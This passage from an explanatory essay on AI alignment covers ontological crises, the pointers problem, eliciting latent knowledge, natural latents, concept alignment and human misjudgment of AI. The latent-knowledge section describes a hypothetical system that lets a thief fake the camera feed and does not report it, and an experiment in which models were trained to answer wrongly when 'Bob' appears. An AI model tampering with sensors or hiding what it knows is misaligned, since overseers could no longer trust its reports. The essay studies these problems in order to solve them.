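A goal can also lose its meaning because a system learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, or ontology. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, it faces what he calls an ontological crisis, because the new model may not contain those things. In his example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer specify what to aim for.

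Programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its readings may tamper with the sensors.

He proposes translating the goal instead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, 1 to 4, and its goal is to stand in place 4, at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, A to E. A program looked for translations in both directions that would let each model stand in for the other. For example, if the agent translates a place from the new model into the old one, predicts there what a step to the right would do, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as it would using the new model directly.

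The best translation matched A with 1, B with 2, D with 3 and E with 4. It matched C with 2 or 3, each with a probability of about a half. The agent's goal therefore becomes standing in E, the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in place 2, the same translation would give B a value of 1 and C a value of about 0.5, but the original goal doesn't determine whether standing in C is half as good as standing in B.

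The corridor is an easy case, partly because the agent can see when it is at either end, which helps line up the two models. Even so, the program got stuck on several different translations, and this one was the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He points out that people face such crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

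### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent starts with an exact goal, but nobody has an exact description of human values. Many human values also concern things people infer rather than observe. For example, the hiker wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls such inferred things latent variables in a person's model of the world. The problem is to work out what these variables correspond to, if anything, in the world or in another model.

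Suppose an AI system tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds a mass killing is taking place, but it rarely appears in the pictures. People rank such a world low when they see graves in a news report, but otherwise they don't notice the killing. The system could conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

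The AI system could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. But people can't predict all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit the concepts of premodern thinkers. Watching what people do is not enough either. The hiker may care about someone whom none of her choices will ever affect, so the system can't learn from her choices how much she cares.

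Wentworth's hardest case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A system that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions, because the model contains ghosts, but if it uses a better model, the person's wish may refer to nothing. Most human concepts correspond to the world better than "ghost" does. Wentworth thinks that even an alien could recognise the pattern behind "tree", because an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. But a system would still need a way to tell which concepts are like "tree" and which are like "ghost".

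Philosophers' disagreement about what a frog's visual state represents has practical consequences. Someone who wanted to give frogs what they value would have to decide whether that state means "frog food" or "something small, dark and moving" before choosing between flies and pellets.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

An AI system may represent the fact that a plan is bad in a form that people can't read. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video people like. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. A system that correctly predicts this video must somehow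 have represented the tampering, but it is difficult to get the system to report it.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second part that answers questions using the model's internal state. People could train it on simple cases where they know what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish. The direct translator converts the information in the model's internal state into human concepts. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The table gives their answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the vault.

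| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply correct answers for the first two cases, where the reporters agree, but not for the faked picture, which fools them too. Any mistakes they make in the training examples will favour the human simulator, which copies those mistakes. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on a contest between people who install sensors and a system that searches for ways around the sensors.

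The direct translator may also be hard to build. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the model records what is at every point in space. That record is simple to convert into the person's description, but a real model may not keep such a convenient record. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

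Some experiments have since extracted correct answers from models that give false ones. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used probes, which are simple formulas that predict the correct answer from a model's internal numbers. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging evidence that answers to easy questions can help extract answers to harder ones. But people already knew how to express the answers to these questions, so the experiment didn't test whether probes can translate unfamiliar concepts.

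Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train networks to describe a language model's internal numbers in ordinary text. An autoencoder learns to turn an input into another form from which it can rebuild the input. Here the other form is text, so the text has to carry information about the internal numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an improvement on earlier tools, whose output has to be interpreted.

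The method doesn't need people to supply correct descriptions, so it avoids directly rewarding a network for copying people's mistakes. But a description can be useful for rebuilding numbers without being true. For example, the networks could use "lizard" for any small green thing and still rebuild the numbers well. Researchers need to test the descriptions separately, ideally in cases where they know what the model has registered.

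### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These problems would be much easier if minds and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that they do. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide variety of other minds will come to use the same concepts. The hypothesis resembles the Platonic representation hypothesis about neural networks but emphasizes the structure of the environment more. It has also led to a theorem about when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's.

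Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose the observations are two photographs of one lizard, taken on different days. For one agent's variable to be a natural latent, it has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once someone knows the variable, one photograph provides no further information about the other.
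- Redundancy: each photograph is enough by itself to determine the variable.

The lizard's species would qualify as a natural latent if it were recognisable in both photographs and were the only thing that connected them. The number of toes would not qualify if a leaf hid the feet in one photograph. In practice, if both photographs show the same animal's markings and size, the natural latent would have to include these too.

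Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if the other agent's variable also satisfies mediation, the first agent can be sure of recovering its own variable from the other agent's if and only if its own is a natural latent. A natural latent is sufficient because any information present in both photographs must pass through the other agent's variable. It is necessary because the other agent could use the whole first photograph as its variable. This satisfies mediation, since someone who already has the first photograph learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. The other agent could equally use the second photograph, so the first agent's variable must be recoverable from either photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition.

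The theorem also has an approximate version, which they illustrate with a coin of unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asks whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Anyone who knows the second batch can nearly always tell, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain by at most

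2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

An average uncertainty of 0.12 bits is small, but it doesn't rule out the mower's mistake. For a yes-or-no concept, two agents could disagree about roughly 1.6% of cases, or 16 plans in 1,000. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan could pick one of those.

The theorem has other limits. Natural latents don't always exist, even approximately, and two agents may not make the same predictions, especially if one has senses that the other lacks. Even when agents know that a translation exists, they still have to work out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. A translation also wouldn't give the dealer's robot the manager's goal.

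Robert Adragna raises the opposite difficulty, that there may be too many natural latents. All the dogs in a collection share the features of dogs in general, but the grey three-legged ones share additional features. Ten dogs can form 1,023 groups, each of which might have its own natural latent, and the theorem doesn't predict which of these latents a system will learn. People's purposes presumably help explain why they have a word for dogs but not for grey three-legged dogs.

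Other critics argue that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that has them. "Humour" and "love", for example, may come easily to humans because of how human minds work, but be much less natural for a machine. If so, the hypothesis would be least reliable for many of the concepts that matter most to human values, even if it holds for concepts such as "tree" and "temperature".

The hypothesis is a claim about what real minds learn, but the theory has advanced faster than the testing. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, formalised some of Wentworth's earlier proofs and criticised the lack of major experiments. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, but that his main aim was to find the right theory. *Natural Latents* contains no tests on neural networks. In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* still criticised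 the work for relying on too few examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

The best available evidence on the theorem comes from research that was not meant to test it. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model to another without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the models had little structure in common. But all of these models learned from human writing. The comparisons of vision and language models are a harder test, and they showed much better agreement on broad categories than on details. This gives some support for natural abstractions such as "animal", but much less for the finer distinctions that an instruction may depend on.

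### Do human-like representations help a system learn values?

A system that infers people's goals from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, has to account for how they see their situation. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show that a system can reach systematically wrong conclusions about people's values if it ignores differences in concepts.

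Suppose a robot sees the hiker walk the long way round a fence that has a gap in it. If the robot assumes that she knows about the gap, it will conclude that she prefers the long route. Now suppose it also considers that she may not know. Before watching her, it thinks there is a 20% chance that she prefers the long route and, independently, a 50% chance that she knows about the gap. She will take the long route if she prefers it or doesn't know about the gap, so the probability that she takes it is

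0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

After seeing the hiker take it, the robot should think there is a 0.2/0.6, or 33%, chance that she prefers it. Rane and colleagues propose this kind of joint reasoning about concepts and values. It reduces the error only if the robot can represent what the hiker has in mind and considers it as a possibility.

Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether agents learn human values better if they judge similarity as people do. The agents repeatedly chose among actions described in text and received a reward based on how people had judged the chosen action. The study began with morality and then covered ten aspects of human values, including fairness and honesty. People and several language models also judged how similar the actions were. Agents whose representations were more like people's generalised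 better to new actions and did less harm while learning.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent has learned that lying to a friend scores 10 out of 100 and helping a stranger scores 90. It now considers misleading a colleague, and estimates the score by averaging the two known scores, weighted by similarity. If it gives misleading a colleague a similarity of 0.8 to lying and 0.1 to helping, its estimate is

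(0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) / 0.9 ≈ 19,

so it avoids the action without having to try it. An agent with similarities of 0.2 and 0.7 would estimate 72 and might well try it.

The size of the benefit is hard to interpret. People may judge two actions to be similar partly because both are wrong, in which case their similarity judgments already contain some of the values the agent is supposed to learn. The tasks also used short descriptions in which someone had already chosen what to mention, whereas a robot in a park would have to detect the lizard in front of it without being told it was there.

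The evidence on learning from few examples is broader but concerns objects instead of values. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths's comparison of vision models, the most human-like models learned well from few examples. Some others did too, but the human-like models were also more robust to unusual pictures and changes in the data. AligNet's gains in one-shot learning are better evidence that changing a model's representations helps, because that experiment changed them and measured the effect instead of comparing existing models.

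Andreea Bobu and colleagues (2023) brought this approach closer to values by asking people which robot movements were similar. The robot learned from these answers which features of a movement mattered to people, then used those features to learn their preferences. The learned preferences generalised better in simulations and a user study. Like the other experiments, this supports the modest conclusion that human-like representations make it easier for a robot to learn what people want, which would include what the dealer wants.

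### How people misjudge what a machine sees

The gap also affects the people who use these systems, because they tend to expect a machine to do well at tasks they find easy themselves. In tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was far better at tracing lines than at counting, but someone who watched it follow one line through a tangle would probably trust it to count the eggs in a carton.

Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people treated an AI system's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence that the system was bad in general, and its success on a task humans find hard as strong evidence that it was good. This distorted their beliefs about the system and could lead them to use it when they shouldn't, or to avoid it when it would have helped. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, people trusted the system less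 after answers that seemed less like what a person would say, even when those answers were no less useful as evidence of its quality.

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied what happens when people act on such beliefs. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 tasks. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable language models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

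A stronger model can leave its users worse off even if it is better on every question. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so it makes sense to use a model only if it is right more than 90% of the time. People trust a weak model with only ten easy questions, it gets all of them right, and they gain 10 points. They are so impressed by a stronger model that they trust it with 100 questions. It gets 85 right, but they lose 135 points on the other 15, for a total of 85 − 135 = −50.

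Showing people which parts of an image a model used doesn't reliably solve this. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) tested visual explanations of image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations tended to make people trust a classifier's answers, even wrong ones, and didn't help them enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who sees a lizard in an image can take a highlighted patch on its back as a good reason for the answer "lizard", even if the network is responding to a texture.

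People can sometimes anticipate a machine's mistakes, though. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) showed people strange patterns that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When asked to guess the network's label, people chose it over the alternatives more often than chance. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers (2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly with the pictures and answer options. Guessing a label when told that a machine has produced one is also easier than noticing, during a task, that a machine may be about to fail.

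Users can learn from experience where a system fails, but updates may undo what they have learned. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2019), people worked with an AI system and decided when to follow its advice. An update that made the system more accurate could still worsen the joint performance of person and system if it introduced errors in cases where the person had learned to trust it.
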